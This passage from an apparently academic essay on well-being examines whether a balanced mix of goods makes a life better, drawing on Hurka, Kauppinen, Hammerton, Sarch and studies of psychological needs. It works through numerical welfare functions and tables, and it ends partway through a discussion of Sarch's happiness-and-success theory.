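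Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and their co-authors instead ask people to choose between small improvements to their present lives. Their 2014 paper *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* estimated the marginal value of different aspects of life from the answers of about 4,600 Americans. Family, health, security, freedom and people's values all scored high, as did happiness itself. The researchers later surveyed 126 aspects and combined them in a weighted sum, which does not allow the value of improving one aspect to depend on the level of another.

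For such small changes this barely biases the estimates, but the effect is then also too small to detect in a single choice. To find it, researchers could apply Debreu's test to people with different starting points, for example by checking whether people with many friends accept a smaller gain in music than others do in place of the same gain in knowledge. But people with many friends may also have different tastes, so it would be better to question the same people again after their friendships have changed.

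### Wanting a life and benefiting from it

All these choices show what people want, which may not be what is good for them. On a desire theory the two are closely linked, but on other theories people can choose badly. In 2012 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people both what they would choose and what would make them happier, in cases such as a well-paid job that left less time for sleep. The answers usually agreed, but some people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Their choices alone don't show whether they were mistaken about what was good for them or cared about something besides happiness, such as a sense of purpose.

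People may also know too little about the lives they are comparing. The students who chose between long and healthy lives were about 20 on average and, as Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon acknowledge, probably had little experience of illness. Satisfaction reports from people who are actually ill avoid this problem. But if satisfaction is only one welfare good among several, these reports show how health and money combine to produce satisfaction, but not how satisfaction combines with the other goods.

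Money is only a means, and health is partly one, so the way they interact may reflect what they help to produce. Suppose Ruth's welfare is simply her health plus her enjoyment of concerts. When she is well, each unit of money buys one unit of enjoyment, but when she is ill, she spends half of it on taxis. Money is then worth twice as much to her when she is well, so she should choose the all-or-nothing toss, even though health and enjoyment contribute separately to her welfare. If she could instead spend the money on a treatment that worked only when she was ill, she might choose the split toss. A better test would offer tosses between lives that differed in friendship and knowledge but had the same health and income. Respondents would still have to avoid assuming that the person with more friends was also happier.

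## Whether balance itself makes a life better

Suppose one life has five units of friendship and five of music, and another has two of friendship and eight of music. Either diminishing returns or complementarity could make the first life better. On the balance view, another reason to prefer it is that an even mix of goods is itself good for a person.

### Hurka's indifference curves

Hurka developed this idea in *The Well-Rounded Life* and again in the 1993 book *Perfectionism*. The goods are perfections, or human excellences. Hurka ranks theoretical excellence, such as knowledge, about equal to practical excellence, such as achievement, and physical excellence below both. But that ranking doesn't settle how to combine the three.

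Hurka draws the indifference curves between knowledge and achievement with the usual convex shape, because the worth of an extra unit of one compared with the other depends on the ratio of the two a person already has. The curves would be straight lines if knowledge and achievement were perfect substitutes. Someone with four times as much knowledge as achievement should give up several units of knowledge for one more of achievement, and someone with the opposite mix should do the reverse.

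Hurka later applied the same structure to pleasure and knowledge. For a person who has had far more pleasure than knowledge, a little more knowledge may do more good than a large increase in pleasure. He concedes that this does not fully answer the worry about mindless pleasure, but thinks the best life available to most people will contain both goods.

The argument rests on intuitions about which mixes are best, and some people have the opposite intuition. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) describes a rival view on which a person should choose any one good and make their greatest achievement as great as possible. On this view, the life with eight units of music is better than the even one, because eight is more than five. Hurka calls both views initially plausible. Some of the rival view's appeal may come from thinking of geniuses, whereas Hurka's ideal is open to people of modest talents.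 Hammerton quotes Hurka as saying that their achievements can have the same proportions as those of a Renaissance life, if not the same size.

This ideal also differs from a claim about welfare, since a well-rounded person might be a more complete human being without being better off. Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, points out that Hurka explicitly denied that the perfectionism of his 1993 book was an account of well-being. Kauppinen and Hammerton both go further and treat balance as good for the person who has it.

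### The dilettante objection

One objection to balance is that people who spread their time over many pursuits may end up mediocre at all of them. Hurka answers by separating the value of a mix of goods from what a person must give up to produce it. Even if balance is good, pursuing it may leave a person with so much less knowledge and achievement that a more specialised life is better.

Suppose again that Ruth's hours have increasing returns, so that t hours of either friendship or music produce t²/10 units. Ten hours of either then produce 10 units, but five hours produce only 2.5.

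| Welfare function | All ten hours on music | Five hours on each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Product | 0 | 6.25 |

In the middle row, all divisions of Ruth's time are exactly equally good. The square root of t²/10 is t/√10, so every hour adds about 0.32 to her welfare, whichever good she spends it on and however many hours she has already spent. Each hour produces more of the good than the one before, but each additional unit adds less to her welfare, and the two effects cancel out.

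A preference for even mixes must therefore be fairly strong to lead Ruth to split her time. If each good contributes its amount raised to the power r, then t hours contribute an amount proportional to t²ʳ. Splitting her time is best only if r is below one half. If r is 0.7, she prefers an even mix to a lopsided one with the same total, but she should still spend every hour on one good.

Specialising also has drawbacks, such as exhaustion and staleness, and Hurka notes that work on one good can sometimes improve work on another. *The Well-Rounded Life* concludes that most people's best lives involve moderate specialisation in one or a few goods. To see how this can happen, suppose t hours produce t³/100 units, which rewards concentration even more, but Ruth is too tired after seven hours on the same activity to produce any more.

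| Hours of music and friendship | Units of each | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.43 and 0 | 3.43 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 3.43 and 0.27 | 3.70 | 2.37 | 0.93 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.56 |

With square roots, Ruth does best with seven hours of music and three with her friends, which is the moderate specialisation Hurka recommends. But the same division is also best for her under a plain sum, which gives no weight to balance. So Hurka's reply works as a defence, because it explains why someone who values balance need not recommend dabbling. It doesn't support the claim that balance is valuable, since the facts about tiredness and practice could justify the same advice on their own.

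### What a value of balance would add

In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz compare Hurka's view with a rule that adds the square roots of the amounts of each good. Under that rule, a life with 49 units of each of two goods scores 14, while a life with 100 units of one and none of the other scores 10, although its total is larger.

An additive view with diminishing returns can have exactly the indifference curves Hurka draws. Under the square-root rule and the rest of the constant-elasticity family, the exchange rate depends only on the relative amounts of the two goods, as Hurka says it should. If the balance view is only the claim that a good is worth more, relative to others, when a person has relatively little of it, it adds nothing to this additive view.

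To make balance a separate consideration, we can subtract a penalty for imbalance. Suppose that with x units of music and y of friendship, Ruth's welfare is

W = x + y − k|x − y|,

where |x − y| is the gap between the two amounts and k is the cost of each unit of the gap. If she has more music than friendship, another unit of music adds 1 directly but widens the gap, for a net change of 1 − k. Another unit of friendship adds 1 and narrows the gap, for a gain of 1 + k.

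| k | One more unit of the larger good | One more unit of the smaller good | Score of (5, 5) | Score of (8, 3) | Score of (10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| ½ | +0.5 | +1.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Neither good has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. Ruth gains 2 if she goes from five units of each good to six, and she gains 2 again if she goes from 500 of each to 501. The value of an extra unit depends only on which good she has less of. Under the square-root rule, the second improvement would be worth much less than the first.

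However, the formula can also be written as

W = (1 − k)(x + y) + 2k × min(x, y),

where min(x, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. If k is between 0 and 1, the penalty for imbalance gives exactly the same scores as a mixture of the linear view and the rule that only the scarcer good counts. One person may say that balance is good in itself, and another that music is worth more when there is friendship to match it, and they can agree about the value of every possible life. In the case of well-roundedness, Hurka sees nothing significant to choose between the two descriptions.

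There may be a small reason to prefer the second description. Hedden and Muñoz mention a "leveling down" objection, borrowed from debates about equality. If balance is a separate good, a friendless musician who loses the ability to play gains something, even if the loss is far greater. That is hard to believe. If music is instead worth less without friendship, the musician loses something of modest value and gains nothing.

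### When more of a good makes a life worse

If k is greater than 1, extra music makes Ruth's life worse whenever she already has more music than friendship. The philosopher Ruth Chang has defended this kind of result. She holds that more pleasure, with everything else the same, may make a life worse by making it unbalanced.

Chang's claim appears to violate Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle by treating balance as one of the respects. They imagine a life with 50 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning, and another with 100 of pleasure and 50 of meaning, and score balance as −2 times the gap between pleasure and meaning. The first life scores 0 for balance and the second scores −100, so the second is worse in one respect and the principle does not require it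 to be better overall. If balance is not a respect in which lives can be better or worse, they see no reason to think the second life is worse.

This saves the principle but does not make Chang's verdict easier to accept. With k at 2, as in their example, raising Ruth's music from five units to ten while her friendship stays at five cuts her welfare from 10 to 5. In real life, twice as much music might make her worse off by taking time from her friends or leaving her tired. But in this case she loses no friendship, sleep or other good, so it is hard to see why her welfare would halve. Only values of k no greater than 1 seem plausible, and at those values the penalty is just another way of describing how the goods interact.

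Hammerton leaves open whether balance itself makes a life better. A k above 0.2 is enough to prefer five units each of two goods to three of one and eight of the other, but preferring five of each to five of one and ten of the other requires a k above 1. Hammerton takes no stand on whether that second preference could be justified.

Hammerton also suggests that a little imbalance hardly matters in a balanced life but does more harm in a life that is already lopsided, which makes the issue harder to avoid. The simplest formula with this feature subtracts a multiple of the squared gap, for example a tenth of it. Five units of each good then score 10, and raising music to ten units increases the score to 12.5. But an eleventh unit lowers it to 12.4, and each further unit lowers it by more than the last. Whatever multiple we choose, there is some gap beyond which more of the larger good makes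 the life worse.

Dividing the squared gap by the total number of units solves the problem. Ruth's welfare is then x + y − (x − y)²/(x + y), which rises with every extra unit of either good as long as she has some of both. Among lives with the same total, each further unit of gap still lowers her welfare by more than the one before. But the expression simplifies to 4xy/(x + y), twice the harmonic mean, so the penalty for imbalance again produces a familiar rule for complements.

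### Great one-sided lives

Hammerton's main argument for balance compares lives that contain the same total quantity of goods, such as those of the moral leader and the person of moderate achievements. This comparison is hard to judge without bringing in diminishing returns. If the totals count units of goods such as knowledge and love, the rounded life may seem better because the first units of each good are worth the most. If the totals measure value, with diminishing returns already included, the intuition that the rounded life is better may be a mistake like that of Greene and Baron's subjects, who discounted large amounts of utility as if they were money.

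Real one-sided lives often contain more good in total than balanced ones, which raises the separate question of whether balance is worth having less overall. Charles Darwin found that years of scientific work had destroyed his feeling for poetry. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall asked who would have wanted Darwin to give up one of his three daily working hours to politics or philanthropy, or to leave the origin of species undiscovered so that he could go on enjoying Wordsworth. But Darwin told one of his daughters that if he could live again, he would read some poetry every day.

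Hammerton thinks both were right, because they were judging different things. On Hammerton's account, the same goods make a life meaningful and make it go well for the person living it, but meaning depends only on the quantity of these goods, while well-being also depends on their balance. On this view, Einstein's life was extremely meaningful although it was lopsided, and being well-rounded didn't make Leonardo da Vinci's life more meaningful. The account also fits noble self-sacrifice, since someone who dies for a cause may gain a great deal of one or two goods but give up the more varied goods of a longer life. The sacrifice can therefore add more to the life's meaning than to the person's well-being.

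Hammerton's starkest example is the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. As a student, Parfit wrote poetry, played jazz trumpet and edited a magazine. Later he gave up almost everything but philosophy, including his yearly trips to photograph Venice and Saint Petersburg, and he and his wife took only two vacations in 35 years. Hammerton argues that a lack of pleasure doesn't explain why this life seems unattractive, because Parfit clearly enjoyed philosophy a great deal, and a lopsided life still seems bad for the person even if it is just as pleasant as a rounded one.

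Balance may make a life better without having value of its own. Parfit had hardly any time for family, so even if well-being were just the sum of the square roots of the amounts of each good, an hour with them might have been worth more to him than another hour of philosophy. Darwin's wish is even easier to explain this way. Hammerton notes that Darwin had the idea of natural selection early and could have spent a little less time on science while still making a substantial contribution. A few lines of poetry a day would have taken away little of a good he had in abundance and given him some of a good he had almost lost. Hammerton's distinction between meaning and well-being could survive this explanation, because if well-being has diminishing returns to each good and meaning does not, the two still differ in the same cases.

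In *The Concept of a Good Life*, Haybron (2020) describes Andreas, a fictional guitar maker who is dying at 74. Andreas has made superb guitars, but he was often irritable and worried, and he wonders whether devotion to his craft kept him from a more rounded life. He decides that he would have been better off making merely excellent guitars for a larger firm nearby. But he thinks he faced a choice between excellence and well-being, that the two lives are roughly on a par, and that he could reasonably have chosen either.

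Admiration for great specialists like Andreas is poor evidence against the balance view, because we can be glad that he lived as he did, and he can be glad too, even if another life would have been better for him. His regrets are also poor evidence for the view, because his life was short of happiness as well as variety. If he had been cheerful at his workbench, he might not have had much to regret.

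### Balance at a time and over a lifetime

A person's life can be balanced even if none of their weeks are. Suppose again that t hours produce t²/10 units of either good, and that Ruth spends one week entirely on music and the next entirely with friends. She gets 10 units of each good over the fortnight, whereas an even split each week would give her only 5 of each. If we multiply her totals for the fortnight, alternating scores 100 and splitting scores 25, but if we multiply her totals for each week separately, alternating scores 0 every week and splitting scores 6.25.

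Counting balance over a longer period therefore gives another answer to the dilettante objection, since people can specialise in different goods at different times. It also makes the value of a choice depend on the past. Kauppinen uses this to defend perfectionism against an earlier example of Haybron's. Angela, a distinguished diplomat, is about to retire at 62 to a villa in Tuscany when she is asked to take on one more crisis. If she agrees, she will serve well for six years, then have five fairly inactive years of retirement before a stroke kills her. Haybron thinks that retiring at once would be better for her, although she would exercise her human capacities more from then on if she continued.

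Kauppinen replies that we should look at Angela's whole life. She has spent decades using her practical intelligence and has neglected her family and friends, so retirement would give her what her life lacks. To support this, Kauppinen imagines another Angela, who has taken it easy all her life and now gets her first chance at demanding work. It seems best for this Angela to accept. The two women have the same options from 62 onwards, and only their pasts differ.

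The pair of cases is persuasive, but Angela is also tired of diplomacy, and the second Angela may well be bored with leisure, so each would probably enjoy a change. To show that balance matters in itself, we would have to imagine that each woman would enjoy both options equally, and then the intuition that balance matters seems weaker. It remains, at least for the second Angela, who would otherwise die without ever having tried to do anything difficult.

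Kauppinen distinguishes two versions of lifetime balance. In the first, every important capacity should have a leading role at some time, and the person may choose when. In the second, the right time depends on the natural stages of human life, so childhood, working life and old age each have their own activities. Neither version lets a person make up for every neglected good later, since some chances never return. Postponement needs a limit in any case, because thirty friendless years would be bad for Ruth while they lasted, even if thirty sociable ones followed.

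To show that quantity and balance can be combined, Kauppinen scores three capacities from 0 to 100 over a lifetime, adds them up with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.8, and subtracts from this sum each capacity's distance from the average of the three. If Angela continues as a diplomat, her levels are 80, 50 and 20. Their weighted sum is 186 and the distances total 60, so her score is 126. If she retires early, her levels are 60, 50 and 37. The weighted sum falls to 169.6, but the distances total only 24, so her score rises to 145.6. (Kauppinen gives 144.6 because of an addition error.) A very high level of one capacity can still make up for imbalance, and Kauppinen uses this to explain why Einstein was right to neglect sport.

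Under this formula, improving one capacity can lower a person's score. Suppose a person's capacity levels are 40, 80 and 30, for a score of 104. If the second alone rises to 90, the score falls to about 101, because the ten extra points add 10 to the weighted sum but more than 13 to the distances. Kauppinen mentions a milder version that subtracts only the distances of capacities below the average. On that version, the same improvement raises the score from 134 to about 137, and with these weights no improvement lowers it.

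### Balanced needs and the full life

Psychologists have tested whether people whose needs are met evenly are happier. Most of this work draws on self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness, or closeness to other people. In 2006 Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec measured how well people's lives met each need and added up the differences between each pair of scores. A person who scores 4 on all three needs has an imbalance of 0, and a person who scores 5, 5 and 2 has an imbalance of 6, although both people's scores total 12.

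Sheldon and Niemiec found that, among people with the same total score, those with more even scores reported higher well-being. The result held in surveys at a single time, surveys that followed people over time, daily diaries and reports by observers, and differences in neuroticism did not explain it. As *Well-being: Does it hang in the balance of basic psychological need satisfaction?* puts it, balance predicted differences in well-being beyond the contributions of each individual need. In 2009, Marina Milyavskaya and colleagues reported a related result about balance between the parts of a person's week rather than between goods. Adolescents did better when their needs were about equally well met in different settings, such as home and school.

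Diminishing returns alone would produce Sheldon and Niemiec's result. If well-being is the sum of the square roots of the three need scores, a person with scores of 4, 4 and 4 has a well-being of 6, and a person with 5, 5 and 2 has 5.89. An analysis that assumes each need has a linear effect will attribute this difference to balance, although in this example each need contributes separately and balance has no effect.

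Balance scores also depend partly on levels. If two needs are measured on a scale from 1 to 7, a person whose average is 6.5 cannot have a gap of more than 1, while a person whose average is 4 can have a gap of 6. People near the top of the scale are all balanced, so a simple comparison of balanced and unbalanced people would make balance look beneficial even if only levels mattered.

Controlling for the total does not fully remove the problem, because needs may differ in importance. Suppose that well-being equals relatedness plus twice autonomy, and that everyone in a sample scores higher on relatedness. Among people with the same total, those with a smaller gap between the two have more autonomy and therefore higher well-being, so balance again seems to help even though it has no effect. Including each need separately, as in the result just described, corrects for differences in importance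 but not for diminishing returns.

A better analysis would allow for a curve in each need and then test whether the needs interact. If the harm from imbalance is proportional to the squared gap between two needs, (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy, then well-being should show a positive effect of the product xy as well as a downward curve in each need. Diminishing returns without interaction would produce only the curves. In Tay and Diener's worldwide survey, each need was associated with well-being largely independently of the others, which gives some reason to expect a small interaction, although the survey's yes-or-no questions were crude.

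A related idea is that leaving one need badly unmet limits how well a person can do, whatever else they have. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary*, looked for such limits among 550 employees in Germany, surveyed once, and 417 in the United Kingdom and the United States, surveyed more than once. They used necessary condition analysis, which checks whether a scatterplot is empty in the corner where people with a poorly met need but high well-being would appear. The results generally supported the idea that the needs are necessary. The limits were tightest for vigour and for motivation that comes from the work itself, and looser for life satisfaction.

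Such limits would count against the view that needs are perfect substitutes, but they are not evidence that balance is good. Under the minimum rule, for example, a surplus of one need does no harm, and a person with scores of 5, 5 and 2 is exactly as well off as one with 2, 2 and 2. An empty corner is also possible under an additive view if each need's contribution is capped.

Christopher Peterson, Nansook Park and Martin Seligman (2005) contrasted "the full life" with "the empty life" in an internet survey of 845 adults. They measured how far people sought happiness through pleasure, through engagement in absorbing activities and through meaning. Each of the three correlated modestly with life satisfaction, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and people low on all three were especially dissatisfied.

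That finding doesn't clearly support balance, because the people with empty lives also had an even mix, with little of anything. If their satisfaction was lower than the separate effects of the three would predict, a first source of happiness does more for someone who has no others. That would make the three substitutes rather than complements, at least at low levels. In addition, the survey asked how people pursued happiness, and a person can pursue pleasure or meaning without finding much of it.

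Gallup's 2020 World Poll asked people whether the various aspects of their lives were in balance. A chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2022* analysed answers from more than a hundred countries and found that people who felt this balance tended to rate their lives more highly. The poll measured a feeling of balance, not the mix of goods in a person's life. Someone with few friends and a quiet job might feel more balanced than someone with many friends and a demanding job. Saying that one's life is in balance may also be partly another way of saying that one is satisfied with it, which would help explain the association with life ratings.

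The same poll asked people whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm one, and most chose calm. That isn't evidence that they prefer balance, since a calm life can be one-sided, as a hermit's is, and an exciting one can include many different goods. Even a clear preference for a varied life would not show that variety benefits people. Someone who works seventy hours a week may long for balance because they are exhausted, and a month's rest might satisfy them. Someone else may want to be well-rounded because they admire people who are, just as Andreas admired perfect guitars, and may be willing to give up some happiness for it.

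## The structure each theory of well-being implies

Whether variety benefits people depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually classify theories of well-being by what they count as good for a person, which leaves open much about how those goods combine. Two people can agree that friendship and music are welfare goods but disagree about whether someone could ever be right to give one up entirely for the other. Some theories settle part of that question, though often less than their supporters think.

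### Hedonism

On hedonism, friendship and music are only sources of pleasure, not welfare goods, so they cannot be substitutes or complements as welfare goods. Suppose Ruth has ten hours to divide between them. An hour with friends always gives her 2 units of pleasure, while successive hours at the piano give her 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and so on. She does best by playing for three hours and seeing her friends for seven, which gives her 21.8 units. She should mix the two only because playing gets tiresome. If a pill made every hour at the piano as pleasant as the first, she should play for all ten hours and get 30.

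A hedonist can say that pleasure has diminishing value, but if the curve applies to the total pleasure in a life, it doesn't change which life is best. The square root of 30 is still larger than the square root of 21.8, and the same holds for any curve that keeps rising, even one with a ceiling. Diminishing returns favour a mix when a person can switch to a good she has less of, and for a hedonist there is no other good. The curve matters only in other settings, such as choices under risk. If value is the square root of pleasure, 16 units for certain are better than an even chance of 36 or nothing, although the gamble averages 18.

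The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven who must choose between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has only faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so on his view the oyster's life must be better if it is long enough. If the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains a thousandth of a unit, the oyster's total becomes larger after 80 million years. Taking the square root of each total would not change when this happens, because equal totals have equal square roots.

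A hedonist who wants to prefer the human life however long the oyster lives has to apply the curve to something narrower than total pleasure. For example, each kind of pleasure could have its own ceiling, so that no number of oyster pleasures would add up to much. This would also give Ruth a reason to see her friends, even with the pill. But hedonists typically hold that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. With separate ceilings, two equally pleasant hours can differ in value because they contain different kinds of pleasure, and pleasantness alone doesn't seem to explain that difference. The hedonist is then in effect treating the kinds of pleasure as separate goods on a list.

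John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures, such as those of reading Shakespeare, are more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure, and that people who have experienced both will prefer the higher kind. This answers the oyster objection but gives no reason to value variety. If another hour of reading always brings some higher pleasure, and any higher pleasure is worth more than every amount of the lower ones, Ruth should eat and sleep only as much as helps her read.

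### Desire theories

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the shape of a person's welfare function depends on their desires. Friendship and music are complements for Ruth if she wants each more when she has the other. If she cares only about the piano, a week at the piano is best for her. A desire theorist still has to explain how a person's desires combine into an overall assessment of their life, and the two main methods can support opposite choices.

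A desire theory can measure welfare by adding up the desires that a life satisfies, weighted by their strength. Each desire then contributes separately, but the goods desired may not, because one desire can be about several goods. Suppose Ruth has a desire of strength 1 to see her friends, another of strength 1 to play the piano, and a third of strength 3 to play for her friends. A week in which she only sees her friends or only plays the piano scores 1, but a week in which she plays for her friends scores 5, because it satisfies all three desires. Friendship and music are therefore complements for her.

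In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) develops a detailed theory of this kind. Sarch groups related desires into projects and removes duplicates, so that wanting the same thing twice does not count double. Each project's contribution to well-being is the person's success in it multiplied by its importance to them and by the worthiness of its aims. To show why worthiness matters, Sarch imagines two people whose only project is smashing icicles on nearby roofs. For one, the work is dangerous, skilled and useful to others, while for the other it is easy and pointless. They care about it and succeed at it equally, but Sarch thinks the first has the better life.

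A project's success, importance and worthiness are multiplied to give its contribution to well-being, and the contributions of different projects are added together. Ruth may therefore do best with one project that she cares about enormously. Contributions also accumulate over time, so a project counts for more the longer she has it. How much duration should matter is disputed. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) defends desire theories against objections about how to count fleeting, long-standing and fluctuating desires.

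Adding up satisfied desires can also favour whatever is easiest to satisfy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure but makes a person wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If each dose satisfies a desire of strength 10, a year of daily doses adds 3,650 to Ruth's total and could easily outweigh her friends and her piano combined. Sarch can reply that the desire for the drug is almost worthless, but a theorist who thinks only desires matter cannot say this.

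The other method uses only a person's preferences between whole lives. Ruth would rather not be addicted, so on this method the drug makes her life worse. Her preferences rank possible lives, and that ranking gives a set of indifference curves, which can have any shape. A ranking alone cannot show whether her goods have diminishing returns, so a desire theorist who uses this method also needs something like her choices between gambles. The method also relies on preferences about lives she may hardly be able to imagine. A person who has never had a close friend could rank friendless lives too highly.

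### Lists of objective goods

A list of objective goods does not determine how they combine. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and adds that each benefits a person even without the others and has diminishing returns. Someone could accept all five goods and reject both of these further claims. Perfectionism does not determine how goods combine either, since Hurka's and Kauppinen's proposed formulas for balance go beyond its claim that a good life develops human capacities.

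Some lists set minimums for their items. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten "central capabilities", things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy, forming attachments to others and playing. Each has a threshold, and Nussbaum holds that a government cannot make up for leaving people below one threshold by giving them more of another capability. This is an account of what justice requires rather than a theory of well-being, but a theory of well-being could use the same structure.

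James Griffin's 1986 book *Well-Being* considers two ways one good could take priority over another. In what Griffin calls trumping, any amount of one good is worth more than any amount of the other. In a discontinuity, enough of one good is worth more than any amount of the other. The table shows how Ruth should spend her ten hours under these structures. It assumes that an hour yields one unit of either good, friendship has a weight of 1, and three units of a good count as enough.

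| Rule | Best week if music's weight is 1.1 | Best week if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 music | 10 friendship |
| At least three units of each, then a weighted sum | 7 music, 3 friendship | 3 music, 7 friendship |
| At least three units of friendship, then a weighted sum | 7 music, 3 friendship | 10 friendship |
| Any friendship outranks all music | 10 friendship | 10 friendship |

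Ruth keeps both goods at both weights only under the rule with two thresholds, and even then she keeps only the minimum of one of them. Once she has three units of each, she should spend every remaining hour on the good with the larger weight.

Thresholds also leave open what to do when she cannot reach them all. If she has only five hours, she cannot get three units of both goods. A rule that counts how many thresholds she reaches would allow five hours of music and none with friends, whereas a rule that minimizes her largest shortfall would give her two and a half hours of each. A strict threshold also ranks a life with 2.99 units of friendship and a thousand of music below a life with three units of each. That ranking is hard to believe for friendship and music, but easier to believe for food or freedom from violence, because someone who falls short of those may be unable to enjoy much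 else.

An additive view has a discontinuity if the contribution of music has a ceiling and enough friendship can contribute more than that. Despite the name, this doesn't require a sudden jump, and Ruth can still trade small amounts of one for the other at a definite rate. A ceiling may also be the best way to understand Hooker's suggestion that no amount of passive pleasure, such as the pleasure of a drink at bedtime, is worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods. Trumping is much less plausible, since it would make a minute with a friend worth more than a lifetime of music.

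In the capability approach, Nussbaum's minimums apply to what people are able to do, so they guarantee that people have varied options but not that they lead varied lives. Amartya Sen, who pioneered the approach, pointed out that a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could eat more. Similarly, Ruth may have every opportunity to make friends and still spend all ten hours at the piano.

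### Enjoying what is good

Hedonists ignore the difference between enjoying something worthwhile and enjoying something worthless, and list theories can rate a joyless life highly. Parfit suggested that each side may have seen only half the truth. Pleasure and objective goods might each have little or no value alone, and people might benefit from having knowledge, love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting it. Shelly Kagan explored a similar theory in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009), on which people are well off to the extent that they enjoy objective goods. Objective goods they don't enjoy add nothing to their well-being, and enjoying other things adds little at best.

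Hurka calls such a hybrid theory "radical" if neither part has any value alone, and "moderate" if each part has some value but the combination has more. A simple radical rule multiplies the objective value of each hour by how much the person enjoys it and adds up the results.

| Activity | Objective value | Enjoyment | Welfare per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the piano | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Seeing friends | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
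| Playing the piano without enjoying it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting blades of grass | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under this rule, pleasure and objective value are complements, and a life with plenty of one and none of the other is worth nothing, whether it belongs to a joyless genius or a delighted grass-counter. But the rule does not require more than one objective good. Enjoyed music and enjoyed friendship are perfect substitutes, so if the figures in the table never change, Ruth should spend all ten hours at the piano.

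It also matters which pleasure goes with which good. Sarch imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal amounts of pleasure and equal success in worthwhile projects. Jill's pleasure comes from her projects, whereas Jack's comes entirely from reading a trashy magazine. Any welfare function that depends only on the totals gives them the same score. On Kagan's theory Jill is far better off, because the pleasure must be taken in the good itself. Sarch is inclined to say that their lives are about equally good, or at most that Jill's is slightly better.

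Hooker's example of the drink at bedtime counts against radical theories, since the drink seems to make a life at least a little better. Hooker also argues that a good can benefit someone who does not enjoy it. In one example, a woman is in a relationship she did not choose and resents it for years, but eventually realises that it is one of the most significant things in her life. Hooker thinks the relationship benefited her all along, though her distress counted against it, and that it would have benefited her even if she had never changed her mind. The example is less persuasive without the change of mind, because if she had resented the relationship until she died, we might reasonably wonder whether it had been good for her at all.

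### Sarch's theory of happiness and success

Sarch's own theory has two components, happiness and success in worthwhile projects, and either can benefit a person without the other. In one supporting case, Bill is too apathetic to have any projects, but he was born with a condition that makes him enjoy crossing the room and flushing the toilet. His life seems to contain some welfare. Hurka reports a case of success without happiness from Sarch's *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012). A person who cannot feel pleasure or pain achieves many remarkable things, and seems better off than if they had spent their life watching paint dry.

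The simplest theory that counts both pleasure and success adds them together, and Sarch rejects it for two reasons. It allows a life without any pleasure to be arbitrarily good, provided that it contains enough success. It also ranks Jerry's life above Kerry's. Jerry enjoys his magazine enormously and achieves nothing, while Kerry has a quarter of Jerry's pleasure and as much success as pleasure. If Jerry has 20 units of pleasure, his life totals 20 and Kerry's totals 10, but Sarch thinks Kerry's success may well make up for the difference in pleasure.

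The case of Jerry and Kerry is a problem for the linear view but not for every additive view. If each component contributes its square root, their lives tie at 4.47. With cube roots, Kerry's life scores 3.42 and Jerry's 2.71. A ceiling on the contribution from success would also deal with the joyless achiever.

However, Sarch wants to limit how good a life can be with only happiness or only success, but not how good it can be with plenty of both. No additive view can do this. If happiness and success can each contribute at most 10, their sum can never exceed 20. This is a better argument for letting the components interact than the story of Jerry and Kerry, but it depends on having a scale that measures how good lives are, since renumbering can turn an unlimited scale into a limited one.

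Sarch first considers a version with thresholds. If a life falls short of the threshold for either happiness or success, it cannot score more than the two thresholds added together. If it reaches both, its score is simply happiness plus success. With thresholds of 5, someone with 100 units of happiness and 4.9 of success scores less than 10, and a further tenth of a unit of success lifts the score to 105. Sarch finds such jumps odd and prefers what he calls the Discount/Inflation Theory, in which each component makes the other count for more or less. With h units of happiness, a units of success and the same threshold t for both, the formula simplifies to

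W = h^f(a) + a^f(h), where f(z) = 2/(1 + e^(−k(z − t))).

The exponent on each component, happiness or success, depends on the amount of the other. It is 1 when the other component is at its threshold, falls towards 0 as the other component drops below the threshold, and rises towards 2 as the other component climbs above it. The constant k controls how quickly the exponent changes. Sarch suggests a value of about 1/t, where t is the threshold, so k is 0.2 in the table, which uses a threshold of 5. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so for amounts in that range Sarch uses one divided by the exponent.

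| Happiness | Success | Contribution of happiness | Contribution of success | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 9.22 | 18.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.71 | 1 | 3.71 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.91 | 1 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.45 | 0 | 3.45 |
| 20 | 0 | 5.01 | 0 | 5.01 |

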